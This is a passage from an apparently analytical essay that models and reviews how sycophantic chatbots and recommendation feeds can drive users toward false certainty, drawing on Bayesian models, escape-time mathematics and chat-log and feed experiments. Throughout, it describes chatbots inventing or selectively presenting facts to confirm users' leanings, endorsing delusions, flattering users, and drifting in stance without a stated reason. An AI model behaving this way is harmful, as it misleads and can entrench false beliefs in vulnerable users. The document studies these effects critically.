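With one outside fact per reply, the threshold doubles to 1/3. She would need 2.6 outside facts per reply at s = 0.6 and five at s = 1. With e outside facts per reply, the factual bot's threshold becomes 5(1 + e)/12, so 1.4 per reply would be enough at any sycophancy rate. Someone who checks an answer now and then is better protected than someone who talks to a chatbot for hours and sees nobody, even if both chatbots are equally sycophantic. This assumes she gives outside facts the same weight as the chatbot's replies, which she may not once the chatbot has persuaded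 her that others don't understand.

The chatbot in the model also never runs out of new facts. Suppose instead that only 20 facts bear on the claim and that the user counts each of them once. A factual bot could then lead her to false certainty only if at least 12 of the 20 pointed the wrong way. The chance of that is about 6 per cent, however sycophantic the bot is. A bot that invents facts has no such limit. A real chatbot can also restate one argument in twenty ways, and the danger depends on whether the user treats each version as fresh evidence.

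The user also never forgets. In the chat-log model of Mehta and colleagues, by contrast, past influence fades, much as an anchor pulls opinions back in other models. Suppose a user of the inventing bot at s = 0.6 had come to believe the falsehood. If her log-odds moved back towards zero by 5 per cent per round, her certainty would hover around 98 per cent. A few supportive replies in a row would still take her past 99 per cent, so the paper's count would usually include her, but her log-odds would no longer grow without limit.

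How the user chooses which answer to voice, by contrast, doesn't affect the threshold. If she always voiced the answer she finds likelier, instead of sometimes voicing the other one, the inventing bot's threshold would still be 1/6, because a user who is nearly certain says the same thing under either rule. But always voicing the likelier answer would raise her chance of reaching false certainty at s = 0.5 from 31 to 38 per cent.

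Chandra and colleagues present their model as an account of "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases like the accountant's. A more basic objection is that this term lumps together conditions that psychiatrists keep apart, as Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*. They also find it superficial to define delusions as false beliefs. A delusion need not be held with certainty, and it often involves a wider change in how a person experiences a shared reality. They suggest that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot could cause such a change, which they call existential drift, without any delusional belief.

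In the model, a catastrophic outcome is 99 per cent confidence in any false statement, even a trivial one. The model explains how a conversation can produce overconfidence but has no term for illness, isolation or attachment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. Such praise isn't evidence for or against any claim, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it.

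### A milder form of agreement

Batista and Griffiths propose a different Bayesian model. Their chatbot doesn't pick the reply that most strengthens the user's view. It makes up an example that would be typical if her view were right. With the likelihoods used above, that example supports her 60 per cent of the time instead of always, so her chance of a step towards the truth is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p).

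This is exactly the chance she would expect from honest evidence, given her belief. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief of many such users never changes. Each user still grows more certain, because she treats the examples as independent evidence when they only reflect her own guess. Applied to a single true-or-false claim, their rule implies that a user who is 69 per cent sure of the truth ends up certain of the falsehood 31 per cent of the time. With Chandra and colleagues' inventing bot at s = 1, the same user ends up certain of the falsehood only about 10 per cent of the time, because the bot reinforces whatever view she already leans towards. The weaker sycophancy in Batista and Griffiths' model can therefore be worse for a user who starts out right, although it gives one who starts out wrong a better chance of recovering.

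An experiment tested the idea with 557 people, using a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence and received a new sequence from a chatbot. The chatbots had different instructions for choosing sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
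|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to praise the participant, but none about sequences | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour | 5.9% |

In the random, confirming and contradicting conditions, every sequence fitted the true rule, so the experiment is closest to the factual bot, which misleads only by selecting which facts to present. Ordinary GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than the random list, and the paper reports that it raised confidence about as much as instructions to be sycophantic. But the central comparison, between confirming and contradicting sequences, wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). The random condition also lost more participants: 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8 per cent in the confirming condition.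 Its better result may therefore partly reflect which participants stayed.

### Does agreement push real decisions further?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite the paper by Chandra and colleagues as a reason to worry, but their own result points the other way. They had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and a control group decided without one.

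The chatbot was sycophantic. It offered 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, so about 62 of every 100 arguments were supportive. If leanings are right half the time, an s of about 0.24 would produce this share in the inventing model, and an s of about 0.5 would produce it in the factual model. Both values exceed their models' thresholds. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite.

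The model of the unaware user can't reproduce this result. Her chance of a step towards the truth rises with her belief in it, so at any s above zero the log-odds of two users with opposite leanings move apart on average. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured choices rather than log-odds. The model may be wrong to give every argument the same weight. People have usually thought of the arguments for their own side already, so one counterargument they hadn't considered can move them more than several familiar points in favour. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that useful information outweighed the flattery. They found that the chatbot made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution.

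A second version of the chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, made people's choices converge less than the first did. The direction of this effect agrees with the model, although even this version didn't drive choices further apart than having no conversation did. The experiment also gave people a separate conversation for each decision, so it doesn't cover someone who returns to one belief for weeks, the situation Chandra and colleagues had in mind.

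Repeated use matters more if the chatbot adapts. In the original model, s never changes and the bot responds only to the latest message. According to Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, a model by Paul Gallacher lets sycophancy change with the user's satisfaction, and this speeds up the spiral. By the thresholds above, it could also make a temporary error permanent. At s = 0.1 a falsely certain user would recover in about 135 rounds, but if her satisfaction raised s above 1/6 in the meantime, the inventing bot could hold her there. (The same three researchers find another threshold in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), where it depends on the user's love of flattery as well as the chatbot's agreement.)

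It is uncertain whether satisfaction would raise s. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants in their experiment considered the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They also compared 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. But Rathje and colleagues (cited by Batista and Griffiths) found that people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use such a chatbot again. Both findings could hold if people like some agreement but not too much. Satisfaction would then raise s only up to a point, and the outcome would depend on whether that point is above or below the threshold.

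## What makes a settled view hard to leave?

A self-sustaining false belief can still end. At the same sycophancy rate, users of the factual bot recover from one far more often than users of the inventing bot, so being above the threshold doesn't determine how hard the belief is to escape.

The word "lock-in" can mean three things. A user may never return from a settled view, however long the loop runs. She may be certain to return, but only after so long that it makes no practical difference. Or early chance events may have determined which view she settled on, so that with different luck she would now hold another. The third can occur with either of the first two. The table sorts the earlier models by these meanings.

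| Model | Can the user return while the loop runs? | Does early chance decide where she ends up? |
|---|---|---|
| De Pasquale and colleagues, no random items | Never | No, her starting opinion does |
| Jiang and colleagues, an item that clicks reinforce | Almost never, once her interest is well away from zero | Only if her interest starts close to zero |
| Rossi and colleagues | Less and less likely, because every article adds to the record | Yes, for anchors inside the band |
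| Dean and Morgenstern, one repeated film | Never | No, her starting taste does |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Not on average, since the estimate keeps getting longer | Mostly not, the starting estimate does |
| Lankireddy and colleagues, little exploration | Less and less likely, because her sensitivity falls | Yes, through her early ratings |
| Carroll and colleagues, Bob and the conspiracy theories | Never, by assumption | No |
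| Chandra and colleagues, below the threshold | Always, but after about 135 rounds at s = 0.1 | Only for a while |
| Chandra and colleagues, above the threshold | Sometimes; at s = 0.5 about one in 2,500 with the inventing bot | Yes |

The user's tastes and opinions don't get locked in at all in the models of satiation, of an optimal controller inside its guardrail, or of a user who limits her own clicking.

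Whether a settled view lasts after the loop stops depends on the model. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader returns to her anchor once she gives up the feed. The viewer of the repeated film keeps her new taste, and the chatbot user keeps her false belief, because nothing in either model would undo the change.

### Two valleys with a hill between them

Physicists have a standard way to calculate how long a return takes. Picture the user's view x as the position of a marble in a landscape with two valleys. The height of the landscape at x is V(x), called the potential, and the marble rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope. The valley floors are stable fixed points, and the top of the hill between them is an unstable one. Outside evidence, such as a news story or a friend's remark, jolts the marble at random in both directions. In symbols,

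dx = −V′(x) dt + σ dW,

where V′ is the slope, dW is the random jolt during a short time dt, and σ is the strength of the jolts.

To leave her valley, the user needs a run of jolts in the same direction that carries her up the slope. If the noise is weak, this takes on average about

(2π / √(V″(well) · |V″(barrier)|)) · exp(2ΔV/σ²),

where ΔV is the height of the hill above the valley floor and V″ is the curvature at each of the two places. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, traces the exponential part to nineteenth-century work on the speed of chemical reactions. Mathematicians completed a full proof for landscapes with several dimensions only in 2004.

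A simple landscape with two valleys is V = x⁴/4 − x²/2. The floors are at −1 and 1 and the hilltop is at 0. The barrier is ¼ high, and the curvatures are 2 and −1, so the average time is 4.44 · exp(0.5/σ²). At σ = 0.30 this comes to about 1,150 time units, at 0.25 to about 13,200, and at 0.20 to 1.2 million. (The formula is about 9 per cent too low at σ = 0.30 and gets more accurate as the noise weakens.)

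In this landscape, a small disturbance near the valley floor halves in about a third of a time unit. If that halving takes the user a day, 1,150 units are nine years and 13,200 units are more than a century. Weakening the outside jolts by a sixth, while leaving the two views and the pull towards them unchanged, therefore turns a view she will probably leave some day into one she will probably keep for life.

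Waiting times vary widely around the average. Berglund cites a proof that they are approximately exponential, so at σ = 0.30 half of all users leave within 800 units and about one in seven stays for more than 2,300. How long a user has already been in the valley also doesn't affect how much longer she is likely to stay. Such a user's record would show a steady view for years and then a sudden change, so a long steady record is weak evidence that she could never change.

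Steady evidence for the opposite view makes a settled view easier to leave than random jolts alone do. If a user sits at −1 and steady evidence pushes her towards 1 with a force of 0.1, her average time to leave at σ = 0.25 falls from 13,200 units to about 760. Above a force of 0.385, her valley disappears and she moves to the other side even without random jolts. She stays there when the push ends, whereas a user with a single anchor would go back.

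Whether a return is slow or may never happen depends on the landscape's shape far out. In the example, the landscape rises steeply on both sides, so the user can't keep drifting away and will eventually cross the hill. With a fully sycophantic inventing bot, the user's log-odds move like a marble on an endless downward slope, so she may never return.

The formula also assumes that the random shocks to her opinion are independent of what she believes. If she stops reading opposing articles as she grows surer, the shocks that could move her out of her settled view get weaker, and the waiting time is longer than the size of shocks in the middle of the opinion range would suggest.

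### A landscape for the user of a sycophantic chatbot

In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh and colleagues derive a landscape of this sort. Their quantity H is the log-odds of a delusional view against an objective one, so it is positive when the user leans towards the delusion. Without a chatbot, she slips towards the delusional view at a rate r₁ and towards the objective view at a rate r₂. A sycophantic chatbot adds a push in the direction she already leans:

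dH/dt = aH − r₂·e^H + r₁·e^(−H) + r₁ − r₂.

The gain a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. If r₁ and r₂ both equal r, the equation becomes dH/dt = aH − 2r·sinh H. Since sinh H is close to H near zero, the outcome depends on whether a is above 2r. When a is below 2r, indecision (H = 0) is the only stable state. Above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and a stable state appears on either side of it.

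The settled views are less extreme than the paper's description of unshakeable convictions suggests. At r = 0.5 and a = 2, twice the threshold, the user settles at 90 per cent confidence. To settle at 99 per cent, she would need an a of about 10.8.

A small initial leaning matters a great deal once there are two valleys. Ghosh and colleagues use r₁ = 0.51 and r₂ = 0.49 in several examples. With no chatbot, these rates give the delusional view a probability of 51 per cent. With a = 2 and the noise described next, the user would spend about 89 per cent of the very long run on the delusional side. (The potential as printed lacks one term, which matters only when the two rates differ. This figure includes it.)

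The noise comes from the sources that the chatbot cites. Their authenticity varies randomly around an average μ, with strength D, and the user gives them a weight k. Authentic sources push H down by kμ, and the variation in authenticity moves H up or down.

The paper gives the long-run distribution of beliefs but no escape time. With r = 0.5, D = 0.5, k = 0.5 and μ = 0, the formula above gives an escape time of roughly 130 time units at a = 1.5 and more than 100,000 at a = 2. For scale, an undecided user without the chatbot loses about two thirds of any small leaning in one unit. The long-run distribution describes someone who has crossed the hill many times, so at a = 2 it is almost no use for describing an actual person.

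### Which remedies follow from the model?

Ghosh and colleagues derive that more authentic sources, or more weight on authentic sources, move the most likely belief towards the objective side. This is expected because authenticity enters the equation as a push against the delusion. The most likely belief can shift without leaving its valley, however. At r = 0.5 and a = 2, the delusional valley disappears only when kμ exceeds about 0.90. A weaker push still greatly shortens the wait to escape. With k = 0.5 and μ = 1, the wait falls from more than 100,000 units to about 110.

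The paper also advises users to keep their love of flattery low and to verify sources, but it assumes they can do both, and its model doesn't explain how. By the paper's definition, a user can't observe μ.

Giving sources more weight helps if they are honestly chosen, but it can backfire if they are chosen to suit the user. Ghosh and colleagues model a factual bot that does this by setting μ = −bH, so the sources push the user further in whichever direction she leans. This raises the effective gain from a to a + kb, where k is the weight on sources. Even a user who is immune to flattery (a = 0) is therefore trapped if kb is above 2r.

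In this model, the fastest way out of the delusion is to stop using the chatbot, an option the paper doesn't discuss. With a = 0 and no cited sources, the second valley disappears, and a user who was 90 per cent sure of the delusion falls to 55 per cent in about two time units. That result depends on the delusion not weakening her natural pull back to indecision.

In one proposed test for sycophancy, a user who is still undecided starts several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the chatbot gives conflicting evidence in different conversations, it may be following her leanings. The test has to come early, because small differences determine which view she settles on only while she is undecided, and once convinced she would have to fake her leanings.

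### An adviser that learns from the user

So far the chatbot has had no view of its own that could change. Suppose now that the user's view is x and the adviser's is y, and that after each exchange the user moves a fraction a of the way towards the adviser and the adviser a fraction b of the way towards her:

x′ = x + a(y − x), y′ = y + b(x − y).

Each exchange multiplies the gap between them by 1 − a − b, so for small fractions the gap closes. Meanwhile the quantity bx + ay never changes, because the two movements cancel in it. When they finally agree, both must therefore be at

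(b·x₀ + a·y₀) / (a + b).

Suppose the user starts at 0.8 and the chatbot at 0. If the user moves by 1 per cent of the gap at each step and the chatbot by 4 per cent, they meet at 0.64. The slower learner has more influence on the result, but the meeting point always lies between the two starting views. Mutual learning by itself therefore leads to agreement and can't make either of them more extreme than both were at the start. The feed in the teaching example could do that only because it showed content more extreme than its reader's current view.

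An agreement of this kind is also easy to shift, because the user and the system can settle at any shared view and no barrier separates one from the next. If an event later moves the user by 0.1, the two settle 0.08 away from their old agreement. With many random events, their shared view keeps drifting.

The outcome changes if only the user has an anchor, meaning a continuing pull towards her starting view. The adviser then moves all the way to her view. If instead the adviser never moves (b = 0) and the user has no anchor, she moves all the way to the adviser's view. A chatbot with a perfectly stable stance can therefore change people's views without flattering them.

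### Counting an echo as evidence

A user and a chatbot who agree can push each other towards extreme confidence if each treats the other's repetition of its own view as new evidence. Suppose each has one private piece of evidence that makes it 60 per cent sure of a claim, which is 0.41 in log-odds. Log-odds from independent evidence add up, so together they should be 69 per cent sure. But in every round, each multiplies the other's latest stated log-odds by a trust factor λ and adds the result to its own private evidence. Neither corrects for the fact that the other's statement already includes its own earlier one.

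If λ is below 1, both settle at 0.41/(1 − λ).

| Trust λ | Resting confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 98% |
| 1 or more | Rises towards 100% |

At λ = 0.5, the discount happens to cancel the double counting exactly. At λ = 1, where each trusts the other as much as their own evidence, both pass 99 per cent confidence after eleven exchanges, although neither has learned anything since the first. Both report their views sincerely, and neither is sycophantic.

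Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a version in which new evidence keeps arriving. Agents try to estimate an unknown number. At each step they make a noisy observation, and then they combine all their own observations with the beliefs that others report. For one AI system and N − 1 human users, let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each human and λ₂ each human's trust in the AI. The researchers' result is that everyone's estimate converges to the true value if

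(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ ≤ 1,

and, with probability 1, fails to converge to the true value if the product is above 1. (The printed theorem refers to the agents' private averages, which always converge. The proof concerns the estimates that include what others have reported.)

Above the threshold, the agents' certainty grows exponentially because they keep adding up echoes, while real observations come in at a steady rate. New observations soon have almost no influence, and the estimate locks in permanently at a value determined by chance in the early observations. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations for each of three products: 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 0.9 the estimates converged to the truth, at 1.0 they moved towards it with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run ended at a wrong value.

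A wrong value in this sense may be quite close to the right one. When a single user makes all the observations and λ₁λ₂ = 1.1, her frozen estimate is about as accurate as a plain average of 40 observations. After 100 observations, however, she claims the certainty that 24,600 would justify. If the product is 2, the frozen estimate is only as accurate as an average of five or six observations. Near the threshold, then, the damage is mostly overconfidence, and large errors occur only when trust is much stronger.

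### What carries over from many users to one?

With 100 users, trust factors just above 0.1 pass the threshold, so Qiu and colleagues call the condition weak. With one user the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one side has to give the other's belief more weight than its stated precision warrants. A user might do this if she sees the chatbot as an authority. If she trusts it three times as much as herself, the chatbot's trust factor for her only needs to be slightly above one third.

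Their simulation with language models applies less well to a single user. One hundred agents, each simulated by GPT-4.1-Nano, held beliefs on one of four topics from a debating forum on Reddit. They consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model, which had access to the group's beliefs. On all four topics, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from one extreme stance to the other.

Averaging alone would have produced agreement somewhere in the middle, so something else pushed the agents outward, though not necessarily double counting. Their instructions required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and forbade calling the issue complex, which could have produced strong statements by itself. The agents also received no new outside evidence, so the simulation can't show whether they would have resisted it.

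Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in people's messages, particularly concepts about morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

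The analysis that comes closest to studying a single user takes the most active 1 per cent and compares each person's messages before and after the switches. All six measures of variety fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The researchers call their evidence preliminary. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that a belief has frozen, since someone can write about a single subject and keep changing her mind about it.

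In their loop, a new version of the chatbot learns from a large number of people during training, so one person's messages make almost no difference. To form a loop with a single user, the chatbot has to learn during the conversation or through a memory it carries between conversations.

### Does the chatbot's own stance drift?

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how far a chatbot's stance moves as its context (the text available to it when it writes a reply) fills up. They asked each model a set of questions, gave it a task, and then asked the same questions again. In some tests the model debated a safety question or a moral dilemma for up to ten rounds. In others it read up to 80,000 words by political writers, or did its own research, and answered questions on political issues. The table gives the share of stated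 positions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

In the notation of two learners, b is clearly above zero for these models from 2025. GPT-5 moved 29 points on a 100-point scale of agreement during a debate. If it had started 80 points away from a partner who held firm, it would have closed about 4 per cent of the gap in each round. If a user moved 1 per cent per round, the two would then meet four fifths of the way from the chatbot's starting view to hers. The estimate is rough, partly because the models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds.

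The debating partners were other language models, and the two models started out disagreeing on the safety questions. A typical user argues less persistently, and often doesn't argue at all. The drift during reading may therefore be more relevant to such a user. It was usually in the direction of the text, and for conservative texts it generally grew with the length of the reading.

In tests with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, Geng and colleagues also blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question. The answers still shifted, and blanking out the sentences did not consistently change how often they did. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific facts in it. If so, a long conversation could move a chatbot's stance on questions the user never raised, and neither the user nor the chatbot could point to an argument that explained the change.

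The models' behaviour also changed, though not always in step with their stated positions. After a debate, the position implied by GPT-5's choices, such as which tool to use for a task, changed in 40.6 per cent of cases. These changes kept growing as conversations got longer, even after stated positions had levelled off, so asking a chatbot for its opinion isn't a reliable check on whether it has drifted.

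In the experiment, Grok 4 only read the political texts in its context. Its parameters did not change, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the paper's first author, describes the model as having been trained on the texts. The drift should therefore disappear when the context does. Geng and colleagues measured the models immediately after each task and leave open how long a shift would last in a system with persistent memory.

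### Chains in which the starting view disappears

A different body of theory predicts that the starting point of a loop between learners eventually stops affecting the outcome. In iterated learning, one learner produces examples, a second learns from them and produces new examples for a third, and so on. Researchers developed the idea to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who use Bayes' rule and share the same prior, which is how probable they consider each hypothesis before seeing any examples. Each learner updates this prior on the examples they receive, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces examples of it for the next learner. In the long run, the share of learners who hold each hypothesis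 equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

For instance, suppose every learner gives a claim a prior probability of 70 per cent, and each message matches its sender's belief 80 per cent of the time. If each learner passes on one message, the influence of the first learner's belief shrinks by about two thirds at every step. If each passes on five, that influence halves about every three steps. Either way, 70 per cent of learners far down the chain accept the claim, even if the first one rejected it.

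People can reach this point quickly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which participants passed the relationship between two quantities along a chain. The chains converged on a straight rising line within one to four generations, regardless of the relationship they started with.

The result depends on how learners choose. If they always pick the likelier hypothesis, a tiny bias can have a large effect. With two messages per step, the prior decides every case in which the messages disagree and has no effect when they agree. In the example, a prior of 51 per cent is enough for 90 per cent of later learners to accept the claim. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes the general point that weak biases in learning can produce almost universal features of languages.

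*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* applies the same idea to people and algorithms that learn from each other's output. For a user and a chatbot, the idea predicts that their conversation will drift towards whatever both their priors make plausible. Language models have such priors, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to reveal them. If the user and the chatbot have different priors, the chain settles into a mixture that depends on both.

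This looks like the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found, but the learners differ in what they remember. Each learner in a chain is new and has only her prior and the latest messages, so she can't count an echo of her own earlier view as new evidence. Qiu and colleagues' agents keep everything and add to it. A chatbot without memory is like a new learner at the start of every conversation, so starting a new one undoes any drift in its stance. But the user keeps her view, and her first message in the new conversation may already express what she came to believe in the old one.

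## Do real users drift as the models say, and how far?

A user drifts as the models predict only if the system's output changes her, that change alters what the system shows next, and each effect lasts long enough for later ones to add to it. Most studies of real people test only some of these conditions, but in April 2026 Mehta and colleagues fitted a model of the whole loop to logs of real chatbot conversations.

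### A loop fitted to chat logs

Nineteen people donated logs containing 390,447 messages. Some belonged to a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and others came through contacts in the media. All had shown delusional thinking. The study can therefore describe how such episodes unfold, but not how common they are or whether chatbots affect other users in the same way.

A language model flagged 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, meaning that they expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. In a check, human raters agreed with 67 per cent of its flags on users' messages and 75 per cent on chatbots' messages, and the model missed about a fifth of the messages the raters flagged. If those error rates hold throughout the logs, the true shares are closer to 13 and 26 per cent.

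The log-odds that a user's next message endorses a delusion are

η = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂,

where α is her baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, z₂ is that of her own, and β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each counts. From one of her messages to the next, each influence changes by

z' = e^(−λ)(z + u),

where u counts the new delusional messages from that source and λ sets how quickly their influence fades. A matching pair of equations describes the chatbot. The table gives the estimates for the average participant. The last two columns follow from the equations, if user and chatbot take turns.

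| Influence | β | Half-life, in messages by the one influenced | Effect on the next message (log-odds) | Effect if the source endorses a delusion every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| User on herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

The user's effect on the chatbot has by far the largest β, but each influence decays by one step before it first acts, so much of that advantage is gone by the next reply. A delusional message from the user raises the chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion in that reply from about 7 to 21 per cent, while a delusional message from the chatbot raises the user's chance from about 5 to 8 per cent. The chatbot's effect on the user lasts longer and becomes the larger of the two after about two more turns.

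In the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest on average, at 1.09 log-odds, while the other three influences averaged between 0.24 and 0.39. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Chandra and colleagues' model of sycophancy omits this influence because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest message.

Because each influence fades, none can grow without limit. If both sides endorsed a delusion in every message, the average user's chance of endorsing one again would level off at about 72 per cent and the chatbot's at about 95 per cent. An episode can therefore last a long time in this model, but it can't become permanent. This is partly an assumption of the model, which gives each person a fixed baseline and resets all influence to zero at the start of every conversation. It therefore can't represent a conviction that grows over weeks.

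### Did the chatbots influence the users at all?

Dohnány and colleagues proposed that chatbots and vulnerable users amplify each other's false beliefs. A rival explanation is that the users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Radio and television have also supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing the delusions.

Mehta and colleagues compared the two accounts by removing the chatbot's influence on the user from their model and refitting it. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the labels, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference gives χ² = 2988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each parameter removed, which is well above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

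The χ² is so large partly because there are so many messages. On average across the 180,921 user messages, the two-way model gives the actual label a probability about 0.8 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model does. The chatbot's influence is very unlikely to be a result of sampling error, but including it only slightly improves the prediction of any single message.

The test also shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next message beyond what her own earlier messages predict. Statisticians call this relationship Granger causality, but it doesn't establish a cause. A shared topic could produce the same pattern. If a user asks for help with her theory of everything, the chatbot's reply and her next message may both endorse the theory, even if the reply didn't change her mind. The labels could add to the problem, because the language model read each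 message together with the three before it. After a delusional reply, it may have been more likely to flag an ambiguous "yes, exactly". An experiment could settle the question, but as Mehta and colleagues point out, it would be unethical to encourage delusions to run one.

### Does the output change people in experiments?

Researchers can run experiments on milder effects. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time.

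Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, seeing the network's answer to each set after giving their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time beforehand. This rose to 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks of trials with the network and 61.4 per cent in the last. Since they answered each set before seeing the network's answer, they had learned the bias and weren't just copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

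The network had learned from the first group and didn't adapt to the second, so the loop was open for each participant, although the paper's title refers to feedback loops. If participants only moved towards the network's answers, they would level off at 65 per cent at most, and by the last block they had covered three quarters of the distance to that limit. A network that kept learning from them could have changed the limit, just as its original training turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15. Glickman and Sharot traced this increase to noise in the answers it was trained on. When they trained the network on random labels with a 3-point bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because that was the best guess it could make.

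In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by 25 percentage points on average. During 30 trials with it, people's own overestimates rose by about 2 points. When 50 other people worked only with this algorithm for five blocks, the average effect was 5 points, and it grew by about one point per block. An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. Participants noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, although the two were equally strong.

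Political views may be harder to shift than judgments about moving dots, which few people hold with conviction. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, each person watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four recommendations. Some people got menus in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, and the others got evenly split menus. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the researchers surveyed people's views about a week before and immediately after.

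The slanted menus changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos among their choices rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and fell by 12 points for conservatives. But on an index of policy views from 0 to 1, most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The fourth experiment used fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme. The researchers found no substantial effect on attitudes in any of the four experiments.

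They calculate that the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The anchored model of Rossi and colleagues, with the fast weights of its main simulations, predicts that a 12-point shift in what someone watches would move her opinion by about 0.046 of the scale after four videos, and a 6-point shift by about 0.023. The experiments could therefore barely detect even these effects, which come from weights that let a single headline change a reader's mind by an implausible amount.

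*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment. In the summer of 2023 the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one that showed only posts from accounts they followed. The experiment lasted seven weeks on average, and 4,965 people completed it. The researchers ran it without X's cooperation and paid participants to keep to their assigned feed. About 85 per cent reported doing so always or most of the time.

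Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

This is good evidence that a feed can change real opinions. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. That is closer to a constant push in one direction than to amplifying each user's own leaning, as most of the models do, although the algorithm did favour each user's own side in posts by political activists. The change in opinion came mostly from Republicans and independents. Democrats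 hardly moved, even though the conservative share of their feeds had risen more. Under biased assimilation, the extra conservative posts should have pushed them to the left, but the sample was too small to test differences between the groups reliably.

### Does the changed user change the output?

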